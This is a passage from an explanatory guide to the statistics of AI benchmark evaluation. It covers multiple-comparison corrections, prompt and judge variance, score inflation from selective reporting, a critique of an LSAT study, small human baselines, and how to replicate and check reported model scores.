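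The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold only to the smallest p-value, divides 5% by one fewer comparison for each larger p-value in turn, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. *A, B, C, or Stable?* uses Holm's method with exact McNemar tests for its 36 comparisons on each benchmark.

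Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly in ordinary paired tests, and three still did after either correction.

The risk of mistaking chance for a real difference is much greater on a crowded leaderboard. The first 21 models in the Vals AI table for GPQA Diamond form 210 pairs. If all 21 were equally good, about ten pairs would still differ at the 5% level by chance. With a Bonferroni correction, a model would have to correctly answer at least 14 questions that the other missed, and miss none that the other got right. Only seven or eight questions separate the 21 models' scores, so a single run could not distinguish any two of them after this correction.

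The margin of error needs a correction for multiple comparisons when someone picks the most striking gap from a finished table, but not when the evaluator chose a single comparison before seeing any scores, such as a new model against its predecessor.

### Errors from the prompt and the judge

More questions reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions, but not the error that comes from using a single prompt. In many evaluations without an answer key, another language model judges the replies, and the choice of judge adds an error of the same kind. Messing includes these errors in the margin. The evaluator first runs a small pilot that combines every question with several prompts, judges and temperatures. A statistical model then estimates how much of the variation comes from each source. In simplified form, with N questions, V prompts and J judges:

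variance of the score = question variance/N + prompt variance/V + judge variance/J + interactions

The usual formula for the standard error includes only the part of the error that shrinks as N grows. In two applications, one on the safety of models' replies and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were about two to three times as large.

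In the safety application, three judge models assessed 141 replies. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges over particular replies for another 16.7%. In such cases, more data can make the usual interval less reliable, because it narrows the interval around one judge's judgments. For example, Messing had three language models judge pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models' replies is better. With 2,000 pairs, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all three judges and five prompts only 78% of the time.

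Messing's intervals contained the same average at least 95% of the time. But they also allow for judges and prompts outside the panel, so they are too wide for an evaluator who cares only about one fixed panel.

Little of this applies to a test with an answer key, because such a test doesn't use a judge. Messing also tested three models on 200 MMLU questions with four prompts. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, while everything related to prompts accounted for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the prompts.

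That range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.65 points between prompts. On 200 questions, the standard error is about 2.6 points, and including the variation between prompts widens the margin of error by only about 3%. On all of MMLU, with roughly 14,000 questions, including it raises the standard error from 0.3 points to about 0.7. An evaluator with a short test should therefore add questions first, while one with thousands of questions gains more from trying several prompts.

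These figures depend on every prompt working. Messing left out a fifth prompt, which had no instruction to answer with a letter, because many replies to it were cut off. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the share of variance related to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

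## Judging a small evaluation by a single developer

Messing disclosed the fifth prompt, so readers can see how much leaving it out mattered. Many small evaluations give them no such chance. One person writes the questions, the answer key, the prompt and the code, decides which runs count and posts the result, sometimes on the day of a model's release. ("Developer" here means the person who builds the test, not the company that built the model.)

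These evaluations are still useful because an individual can test a model within hours and usually has no stake in its sales. Some cover subjects that rarely appear in release tables, such as Ovcharov's evaluation on Ukrainian law. Others are quick checks of a narrow question, like the 120-question test that showed which subjects Claude Fable 5's filter blocked.

They can also use unpublished questions. Philip, from the YouTube channel AI Explained, runs SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. Its questions are private, which makes contamination less likely, and people with PhDs in several fields have vetted them. Philip also pointed out errors in MMLU in August 2023, the year before experts systematically re-examined it. But Philip's page invites sponsorship and enquiries about testing private models, so it is worth asking who paid for a particular test, even when the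 benchmark is independent.

The main weakness is that nobody else checks for mistakes. A developer who misunderstands a subject may put a wrong answer in the answer key, then take a model's correct reply as proof that the model is weak.

### Choices made after seeing the results

Suppose someone tries several set-ups on a new model and publishes the best score. The model's true score is 90% under every set-up, and the scores differ only by chance. In the earlier example of a model at 90% whose mark changes on 12 of 198 questions between runs, the standard deviation of a single run was 1.2 points. With the same instability per question, the standard deviation would be about 2.5 points on a 50-question test.

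On average, the best of k such scores exceeds the true score by the standard deviation times a factor that grows with k. The factor is 1.54 for ten set-ups.

| Set-ups tried | Average inflation, 198 questions | Average inflation, 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

The table assumes a fresh run for each set-up. Marking one set of replies under ten different rules inflates the score less, because most of the random error is the same in all ten results. If some set-ups really are better than others, the best score will be further above the average.

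A two-point bias in a model's score has little effect on a claim that the model is good at science. It matters a lot in a comparison with a rival if the tester tuned the set-up on the new model and ran the rival once, because the difference between their scores then includes the whole bias. The usual standard error does not measure this bias.

An honest tester can still inflate a score. A tester who expects 90% and gets 70% will look for a bug, and may well find one, but will probably publish if the result is 94%. Dropping ambiguous questions can also inflate the score if the tester rereads only the ones the model got wrong. If a model gets 45 of 50 right and the tester discards two of the five failures as ambiguous, the score rises from 90% to 93.8%. Those two questions may really be ambiguous, but some of the 45 that nobody reread may be too.

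Changing a set-up after seeing results can be reasonable if the evaluator discloses the change. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction to its *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of factual recall, to stop models from declining to answer. It chose the wording by testing nine candidates, as well as the question with no instruction, on 12 models and all 1,000 questions. It published this history and retired the scores measured without the instruction. An individual with a small budget can get similar protection by choosing the set-up on half the questions and reporting the score on the other half.

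### Results that nobody posts

Selection also affects which evaluations get posted. A model with a true accuracy of 98% has a 21% chance of a perfect score on a 77-question exam (0.98⁷⁷). If 20 people each ran that exam once, about four would see a perfect score. They would have good reason to post it, while people who saw 75 out of 77 might not. Readers could then conclude that the model never makes mistakes, even though every post was accurate.

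Nobody can correct exactly for selective posting, because the number of unposted results is unknown. It is a good sign when an author publishes every result from a plan with several models and prompts, including the dull ones, because readers can then work out how surprising the best result is.

### A perfect score on the LSAT

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) allows that calculation. In this single-author preprint from April 2026, Ku tested eight models on the April 2025 LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In the headline result, Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly.

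Ku ran each model with three prompts: a plain question, a detailed method with an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. For the five best models, that makes 15 combinations. Ku also put 1,037 questions from ten older LSATs to the same models with the same prompts. If p is a model's accuracy on those questions, its chance of a perfect score on a test of 77 similar questions is p⁷⁷. Adding up this chance for each model's three prompts gives the number of perfect scores to expect:

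| Model | Accuracy on 1,037 questions | Right out of 77, by prompt | Perfect scores expected | Perfect scores obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6–98.8% | 76, 76, 76 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.8–98.0% | 76, 74, 74 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8–98.6% | 74, 74, 76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7–97.9% | 76, 77, 77 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 96.5–97.2% | 77, 76, 74 | 0.27 | 1 |
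| **Total** | | | **3.22** | **3** |

There were three perfect scores, about as many as expected. The headline therefore adds almost nothing to the larger set's finding that these models miss about one LSAT question in 50. It is also weak evidence of which model is best. Kimi K2 Thinking had the lowest accuracy of the five on the larger set, while GPT-5 had the highest but never got all 77 right.

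The calculation assumes that the April 2025 test was as hard for the models as the older tests. The scores fit that assumption, since the 15 combinations averaged 98.1% on the new test and 97.9% on the old ones. But the old questions predate every model's training cutoff. If the models had memorized some of them, their true accuracy would be lower and the expected number of perfect scores would fall. The 15 results also aren't independent, because all the models answered the same 77 questions. That doesn't change the expected number, but it makes totals well above or below three more likely.

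In two further experiments, each of the five models got two more single-answer scores on the same 77 questions, one with the options shuffled and one from a fresh sample. None of these ten scores was perfect. Kimi K2 Thinking got 76 and 75.

The weaker claim that some models reached the top LSAT score of 180 is better supported. According to Ku, 76 right answers also earn that score. By that standard, ten of the 15 combinations reached it, including GPT-5 with all three prompts.

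### What the larger set adds

The study is better designed than most release-day posts. The main test is newer than every model's reported training cutoff, so memorization is unlikely to explain the scores. The second set of questions is 13 times as large and shows which findings from the main test's 77 questions were due to chance.

On the short test, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Llama 8B scored 53.2% with the plain prompt and 70.1% when told to give only a letter, a difference of 13 questions (p = 0.01). On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2% and 62.7% with the same two prompts, so someone who ran only the short test could have published a 17-point gain that the larger test did not show.

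Ku used equivalence tests to check whether the data could rule out score differences larger than a chosen margin of two points. Over all 1,037 questions, the scores of all five leading models stayed within that margin for every pair of prompts and when Ku shuffled the options. This is good evidence that neither the choice of prompt nor the order of the options produced their high scores.

The paper also has errors that a second reader might have caught. Ku reports in the main results that Claude Opus 4 passed nine of nine equivalence tests across prompts, but the detailed results in the appendix show eight passes. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main results give eight passes and the appendix five. The missing passes all concern individual sections of the exam, so the overall finding stands. Elsewhere, the paper reports that a small model gave five identical answers on 22.1% of all questions but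 on 0.0% of the questions in each of the two sections, which is impossible.

A more serious problem is that the data contradict one of Ku's interpretations. Ku writes that the leading models repeat their errors so consistently that voting over five answers can't fix them. On the larger set, the five leading models made about 142 errors in their first answers. Voting corrected 68 of these and introduced 11 new ones, a net reduction of 40%. Ku dismisses the gains as negligible because no score rose by as much as two points. Yet when turning on GPT-5's thinking added 3.4 points, Ku argued that a gain of that size matters when scores are near the maximum because it removes so many of the remaining errors. The same argument applies to voting, which removed 18 of GPT-5's 28 errors.

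Ku also chose the more striking figures for the abstract. It says that turning off thinking lowers accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4 lost that much on the 77 questions, a difference of six answers, but only 2.5 points on the larger set. Ku also reports that another small model improved from 51.9% to 63.6% when a trained grader picked the best of its five answers. That gain of nine questions was measured only on the 77 questions, where a 13-question effect had appeared that was absent on the larger set, so it needs a larger test too.

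### An author audits a ranking

A developer working alone can find many such problems. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) re-examines a ranking from Sarkar's own study of eight open model variants. Each model had to list the rules and conditions in a written prompt, rather than answer multiple-choice questions. Sarkar measured how much the lists from identical requests overlapped. The average overlap ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, where 1 means that the same items came back every time.

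The handling of duplicates affected the results more than any other choice. Sarkar had collected the data in several rounds, so some combinations of model and prompt had more than one set of results. It was reasonable to keep either the round with the larger budget or the earliest round. Switching from one rule to the other changed four of the eight rows, moved three models to different ranks, and lowered the study's headline figure, the share of combinations with perfect overlap, from 27.6% to 20.5%. Sarkar's first attempt at this comparison mistakenly changed only one row and found a shift of four points instead of seven.

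Other conclusions depended on details of the software:

- One analysis asked how many repeats it takes for an average to settle down. The documentation described the tolerance as relative, but the code used an absolute one. The two readings gave 80 and 50 settled cases out of 98.
- An earlier version of the study had called two Chinese companies' models inaccessible. Sarkar later found that the test program gave up after 60 seconds, which is too short for some models that reason at length, and withdrew the claim. The models are gone, so the cause remains unproved.

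Sarkar then tested the ranking by redrawing the prompts at random 10,000 times and re-ranking the models each time. The model in last place, gpt-oss-120b, stayed there in 99% of the usable draws, and the one above it kept its place in 86%. The top two kept theirs in 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The top model had results for three prompts, and the second had results for 22.

Uneven coverage may also explain the gap between two versions of the MiniMax model, which scored 0.96 and 0.70. The two versions had perfect overlap on the only two prompts they both completed.

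Sarkar considers only one of the seven audited claims and assumptions still strongly supported, namely that gpt-oss-120b was the least consistent model tested. That model also did much worse than the smaller gpt-oss-20b on the 18 prompts they shared. We can't tell from one study how common such problems are, and an author auditing their own work may overlook the assumptions they are most attached to. But Sarkar found the analysis errors without collecting new data, mostly because the study's raw outputs had been saved.

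### Nine people as a human baseline

Small evaluations often compare a model with people, and the human score has a margin of error too. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* calls this baseline provisional.

Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary by a browser company, reports that each person answered 25 randomly chosen questions and that together they covered all 204. If so, the nine people gave 225 answers, and at least 183 of the questions were answered by only one person. The summary may be incomplete, since it also gives the best human score as 95.4%, and scores on 25 equally weighted questions can only be multiples of 4%.

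Nine equally able people would get different scores on 25 questions, with a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance alone. Real people also differ in ability, so suppose the standard deviation was 10 points. The standard error of the average is then 10/√9, or 3.3 points. With so few people, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors on each side of the average, from 76% to 91%.

That was precise enough for the benchmark's original claim. The best model at first, o1-preview, scored 41.7%, far below any plausible human average. By November 2025, SimpleBench listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 76.4%, near the bottom of the range. In September 2026, according to Tabbit, the top four models scored between 82.4% and 86.6%, well inside the range. The baseline is now too imprecise to support the claim in the title of SimpleBench's page that everyday human reasoning still surpasses frontier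 models. A claim that AI now beats people on the test would also need a larger human sample.

The comparison also has a problem that more participants wouldn't fix. Tabbit reports that the organisers warned participants about wordplay and other traps, but the standard prompt for models, as Epoch AI prints it, asks for the most realistic answer without mentioning traps.

A reported human score may not be an average. The human baseline on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, is 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that this means at least two people solved at least part of each task, out of an average of nine or ten who tried it. The post suggests about 53% as a fairer figure. For the next version of the test, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a baseline that depends less on luck, because the original baseline used the second-best human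 result for each level.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call for more rigour and transparency in human baselines and offer a reporting checklist. For a small evaluation, a developer should at least report how many people took part, who they were, which questions they saw and what instructions they had.

### What peer review can fix

Peer reviewers might have caught Ku's mismatched counts and the claim that voting can't correct errors, since both are visible in the paper. They are much less likely to catch a wrong answer key, a bug in the extraction code or nine discarded prompts, because they rarely rerun an evaluation and can't see set-ups the author doesn't mention.

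Review is also slow compared with how long models stay available. Sarkar finished measuring on 11 June 2026, and the provider withdrew four of the eight ranked models on 15 July. A reviewer who received the paper in September could not have retested those four.

Peer review doesn't guarantee sound questions either. MMLU appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2021 despite its errors. An outsider who reads the raw replies in the first week may do more to check an early score than reviewers who read the finished paper six months later.

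### A checklist for readers

This list starts with the items whose absence most weakens confidence in the results. A missing item isn't evidence of a mistake, and the developer will often supply it if asked.

1. **The counts.** Look for the number of questions, right answers and runs. A post with only a model's name and a percentage is a reason to run a test, but it can't support a comparison.

2. **The system.** The post should give the exact model name, the date, the provider and the reasoning effort. Without them, the score may describe a different model or setting, so don't compare it with anyone else's.

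3. **The questions and the key.** Find out where the questions came from and whether a second person checked the answers. If nobody did, ignore small gaps and be wary of low scores. A high score needs a different check, for questions that the model could have seen or guessed.

4. **The replies.** The author should say how many replies were missing or unreadable and how the score counts them. If this is missing and the score is surprisingly low, suspect the software before the model.

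5. **Every set-up tried.** If the author doesn't say how many there were, assume several. Treat a lead of less than about two points on 198 questions, or four on 50, as no lead at all, even before allowing for ordinary chance error.

6. **A known model.** An older model should have gone through the same set-up and come out near its established score. Without this check, don't compare the result with scores from other evaluators. A comparison between two models that the author tested side by side loses less.

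7. **The comparison group.** If the post doesn't say how many people took the test and under what conditions, disregard the human comparison and keep the model's score.

8. **The margin of error.** Its absence costs little, because a reader can calculate a rough one from the counts. It costs more when many questions come from a few sources.

9. **The code.** Epoch AI plans to name the exact version of its code behind each run. If the prompt and the replies are public, missing code makes a result harder to repeat but not much less believable.

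Ku's study does well on the counts, the set-ups and the second set of questions. Its main weakness is how it words its conclusions. A sound claim from the data would be:

One researcher tested five leading models from 2025 on the 77 questions of the April 2025 LSAT, using three prompts with each model. The models got between 74 and 77 questions right, with perfect scores in three of the 15 combinations of model and prompt. On 1,037 older questions, which they may have seen in training, they scored 96.5% to 98.8%.

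An overclaim from the same data would be:

> Kimi K2 Thinking has achieved a perfect LSAT score. AI now reasons without error and has overtaken the best law students.

The first sentence of the overclaim is true, but it reports only one of 15 results and omits the same model's results of 76 and 74. "Without error" implies reliability on the basis of one pass, although the same model missed about 3% of the older questions. The study doesn't support the comparison with law students because it tested no people. Applicants also sit the LSAT under time pressure, while Ku sent the models each question in a separate request.

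## Replicating an early result

Replication is a new attempt to obtain the same result, preferably by other people. Ku's repeat tests of Kimi K2 Thinking on the same 77 LSAT questions were a modest form of it. Most published scores are never replicated. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

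### Four ways to repeat a test

There are four ways to repeat a multiple-choice test, and each can expose errors that the cheaper ones miss. The costs below are rough estimates for GPQA Diamond and GPT-6 Astra, at 10,000 tokens per reply:

| What to repeat | What it can expose | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the saved replies again | Misread answers, miscounted missing replies | An hour or two, no calls |
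| Run the same code again | A lucky run, a passing provider fault, a changed model | About $100 per run |
| Write a new implementation | Bugs in the code, choices the author didn't report | The same calls, plus a day or two of programming |
| Use new questions of the same kind | Memorized questions, a faulty answer key, an unusual set of questions | Weeks of specialists' time |

It makes sense to work down the table. If re-marking the replies moves the score from 85% to 93%, a new run isn't needed to show that the first figure was wrong. Running the old code before writing new code shows how much the score moves when the software stays the same, which makes a mismatch easier to interpret. If the model may soon become unavailable, it makes sense to do the runs first and the marking later.

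A new implementation works best if the second programmer sees only the published description, not the code. Any question they must ask the author points to something missing from the write-up. On a multiple-choice test, the new score should be close to the old one. On tests where a model acts over many steps, the surrounding software can affect the score far more. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's.

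New questions are the hardest part of a replication to get right. The 250 GPQA questions outside Diamond are a poor second set because they are just as public and include the questions on which the expert checkers disagreed with the key. If a model scores lower on them than on Diamond, it may have memorized Diamond, or the other questions may simply be worse. Ku's ten older LSATs were a better match because both sets came from the same kind of exam.

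### Eight reported scores against Epoch AI's

The best evidence on how well early GPQA Diamond scores hold up comes from Epoch AI, which compared reported scores with its own for eight models, one per developer:

| Model | Reported | Epoch AI | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
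| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. That conclusion holds for large overestimates, but the test is too weak to rule out small ones, because the gap for any one model has to reach about 4 to 6 points to be significant.

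When the models are considered together, however, six of the seven figures that came from developers were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points, or about two questions. A simple 95% interval for that average, calculated from the spread of the seven differences, runs from 0.2 to 2.1 points. The count of six out of seven is weaker evidence, since seven coin tosses split at least that unevenly one time in eight. The seven exclude Mistral's model because Mistral published no GPQA score, and Epoch AI instead used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

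The standard errors also make the test too lenient because they include uncertainty from the choice of questions. Both sides used the same questions, so that uncertainty should cancel out in the comparison. The standard errors for Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro match the usual formula for 198 questions, which includes this uncertainty. The other five are smaller, but still much too large to reflect only the variation between repeated runs.

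How much stricter the test should be depends on how many runs each developer averaged to get its score. In the earlier example, a model's score had a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs. If the developer ran such a model once and Epoch AI ran it 16 times, a gap would have to reach about 2.5 points to be significant, and Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 would all still pass. If both sides averaged 16 runs, the threshold would fall to about 0.9 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 would fail.

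A gap of about a point may arise because developers know better settings for their own models, or because Epoch AI's set-up makes a model miss a question or two, so it isn't necessarily evidence that developers inflate their scores. NIST measured GPT-5 at 86.9% and DeepSeek R1 at 72.6%, above both the developers' figures and Epoch AI's. But NIST's table labels the test only "GPQA", so its scores may come from a different subset, which would make them not comparable.

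The comparison table included only each developer's best model, so it also left out the worst discrepancy Epoch AI knew of, an unexplained ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Reuel and colleagues found much more disagreement across benchmarks in general. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Two published scores with the same label are therefore often not interchangeable. But the threshold doesn't account for chance or differences in set-up, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all replications fail.

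### When the scores don't match

Reflection 70B is the best-known failure. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up OthersideAI, released this modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. Artificial Analysis tested it and found that it did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).

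Shumer said that the upload had mixed the files of several models, and he gave selected testers access to a private API. Artificial Analysis got better results through the API but could not confirm which model it was testing. Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reports that these results were still worse than Shumer's.

A month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied training data for the model, released the weights, the data and the evaluation code, along with new scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives both sets:

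| Test | Announced | Re-run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9 | 90.9 | +1.0 |
| GPQA | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91.0 | 89.0 | −2.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1 | 87.6 | −2.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 99.2 | 95.2 | −4.0 |
| MATH | 79.7 | 70.8 | −8.9 |

Chaudhary had found that a bug in how the code handled replies from an outside API inflated some scores, including the two maths scores. Running the same code again could easily have reproduced the inflated 99.2%. The two multiple-choice scores barely changed, but the people who made the original claims also did the re-run, so it only weakly supports those scores. Some users also suspected that the private API had passed their requests to Claude, which Chaudhary denied. One critic pointed out that a month was long enough to train a different model.

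In the second case, the early scores were too low. After Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, Artificial Analysis found that its marking had been too strict. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Artificial Analysis began to accept "The best answer is A" as a valid reply, which significantly changed scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. On its index of seven tests, Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43 and the larger Maverick from 49 to 50. If the tests had equal weight and only those two changed, Scout's scores on them rose by about 25 points on average.

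A mismatch between the original score and the replication shows that at least one of them is off, but not which. If both teams saved the model's replies, they can trace the cause by running both sets of replies through both marking programs, which gives four scores. If the score changes with the program, the marking is at fault. If it changes with the replies, the cause lies earlier, in the prompt, the settings, the provider or the model itself. The teams can then change one of those at a time, on the questions where the two sets of marks differ.

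### Whether rankings replicate better than scores

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that people look to benchmarks for the wrong thing, because accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, while the order of the models does "to a surprising degree". The main evidence comes from image recognition, where models kept roughly the same order on two very different sets of pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The order also held on ImageNot, which researchers filled with noisy web images to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible.

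In Epoch AI's comparison, all eight reported scores differed from Epoch's own, but the models ranked in the same order on both sets of scores.

Hardt doubts that the pattern holds as well for language models. They train on whatever the web contains, so a weaker model may score higher because its training data included more material relevant to the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it, but outsiders usually can't do this with closed frontier models. A second problem is that many rankings now combine several tests, and adding a weak model to them can change the order at the top. This doesn't affect the order on a single test like GPQA Diamond.

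Recent studies mostly find stable rankings, partly because of how they test for stability. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) drew random halves of its 899 questions and ranked the top ten models on each. These rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.89 with the full ranking, where 1 means an identical order. That is equivalent to reversing two or three of the 45 pairs of models. But each half was part of the full set, which raises the agreement. The paper warns against ranking models less than about two points apart.

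*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared scores on public agent tasks with scores on a separate held-out set, which is a fairer check. The scores differed by 2.7 points on average, and Kendall's τ was 0.87, so about 20 of the 300 pairs changed order.

Replication by a different team gives weaker results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own rankings with those from Stanford's HELM on 14 shared benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten of them. It was 0.25 on the other four, which had free-response questions and strict marking, probably because the prompts led models to format their answers differently. The paper reports strong agreement on multiple-choice tests, but the two projects had only three models in common. With so few, swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so a swap on about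 half the benchmarks would produce an average of about 0.74.

How well a ranking replicates depends mainly on the gaps between the models. Suppose two models score about 90% on GPQA Diamond, each with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs, and their marks have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that the better one comes out ahead in a single run of each is then:

| True gap | Same 198 questions | 198 new questions |
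|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 61% | 59% |
| 1 point | 72% | 68% |
| 3 points | 96% | 92% |

So Hardt's argument holds for models several points apart but not for the leaders on a saturated test. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Vals AI ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, while Artificial Analysis has 3.8 Flash in its top three but not 3.1 Pro Preview.

### What to save and publish

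Some results become impossible to replicate within weeks because the provider withdraws the model, as happened to half of the models in Sarkar's ranking, or reuses its name for a new version. The only remaining check is then to re-mark the saved replies. If the questions are private, outsiders could not repeat the test even while the model was available.

The question-by-question logs that Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes are a good standard. An individual can do nearly as much with one folder that holds:

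- the question file, with the order in which each model saw the options
- every full reply, with the settings, the date and the model name
- a table of marks, with one row per question and one column per run
- the code, with the version numbers of the libraries it uses

The table of marks takes almost no space and is probably the most useful item for other people. They can use it to run a paired comparison against their own model, drop questions whose answer key later turns out to be wrong, or correct the margin of error for questions that share a source. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that the starting scores several papers on mathematical reasoning reported for their models differed from the scores in official releases or standardized tests. They asked that future papers include the model's output for each question.

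According to Reuel and colleagues, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat them. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, though a missing temperature matters less for the newest models, where evaluators can't set it. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them.

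The argument against publishing all questions and replies is that they end up in training data. A reply can do more damage than the question alone because it may contain a worked solution. Epoch AI makes visitors to its logs solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs that collect text from the web. This is a modest barrier, since anyone who gets past it can copy the text elsewhere.

If a benchmark is already public, as GPQA Diamond is, publishing replies behind such a barrier does little extra harm and has a large benefit. If the questions are private, the author can still publish the marks, the settings, the code and a few sample questions that they then retire. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash can later be used to prove that the questions stayed the same, but at least one outsider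 has to read them to judge whether they were any good.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Chaudhary said that the new tests had reproduced all but two of Reflection 70B's scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, replied that at least four had changed. Two of the six scores had moved by more than 3 points and four by more than 1.5, so either claim could be right depending on how much change was allowed, and nobody had set a limit beforehand.

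An equivalence margin is the largest difference between the original and replicated scores that would leave the original claim intact, so it should depend on the claim. A 3-point margin is reasonable for a claim that a new model beats its predecessor by 6 points, because a replication within 3 points of the new model's published score leaves at least half of the lead. The same margin is too wide to test a claim that the model beats a rival by 1 point.

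The usual significance test won't do here, because a small or noisy replication will nearly always find "no significant difference". An equivalence test asks for more. The evaluator calculates a 90% interval for the difference between the two scores, which corresponds to a 5% error rate on each side, and there are three possible verdicts:

- The whole interval lies inside the margin, so the result has replicated.
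- The whole interval lies outside the margin, so it has failed to replicate.
- The interval crosses the edge of the margin, so the test is inconclusive.

Suppose someone publishes a score of 89.9% on GPQA Diamond from one run. A second person sets a margin of 3 points, runs the same questions four times and gets an average of 88.6%. The difference is −1.3 points. If a single run has a standard deviation of 1.24 points, the calculation is:

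standard error = 1.24 × √(1/1 + 1/4) = 1.39

90% interval = −1.3 ± 1.645 × 1.39 = −3.6 to +1.0

By the standard set in advance, this replication is inconclusive, because the true drop could be more than 3 points. Many people would still call it successful, as the difference is far from significant. More runs by the second person would help only a little, since most of the error comes from the single original run. If the original score had also been an average of four runs, the standard error would be 0.88 and the interval −2.7 to +0.1, which would count as a success.

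If the same method were applied to Epoch AI's comparison, using its published standard errors, none of the eight scores would pass with a margin of 3 points, and three (Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen 3) would pass with a margin of 5. Those standard errors are too large for comparing scores on the same questions, so this understates how closely the scores agree. Even so, finding no significant difference between two scores does not show that they are the same.

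A replication on new questions needs a wider margin. For a single run scoring about 90% on 198 questions, the standard error is 2.1 points when it includes variation from the choice of questions, so the original score alone adds 3.5 points to each side of the interval. No second test, however long, could confirm the score to within 3 points. It is more realistic to test the same pair of models on the new questions and set the margin for the difference between their scores.
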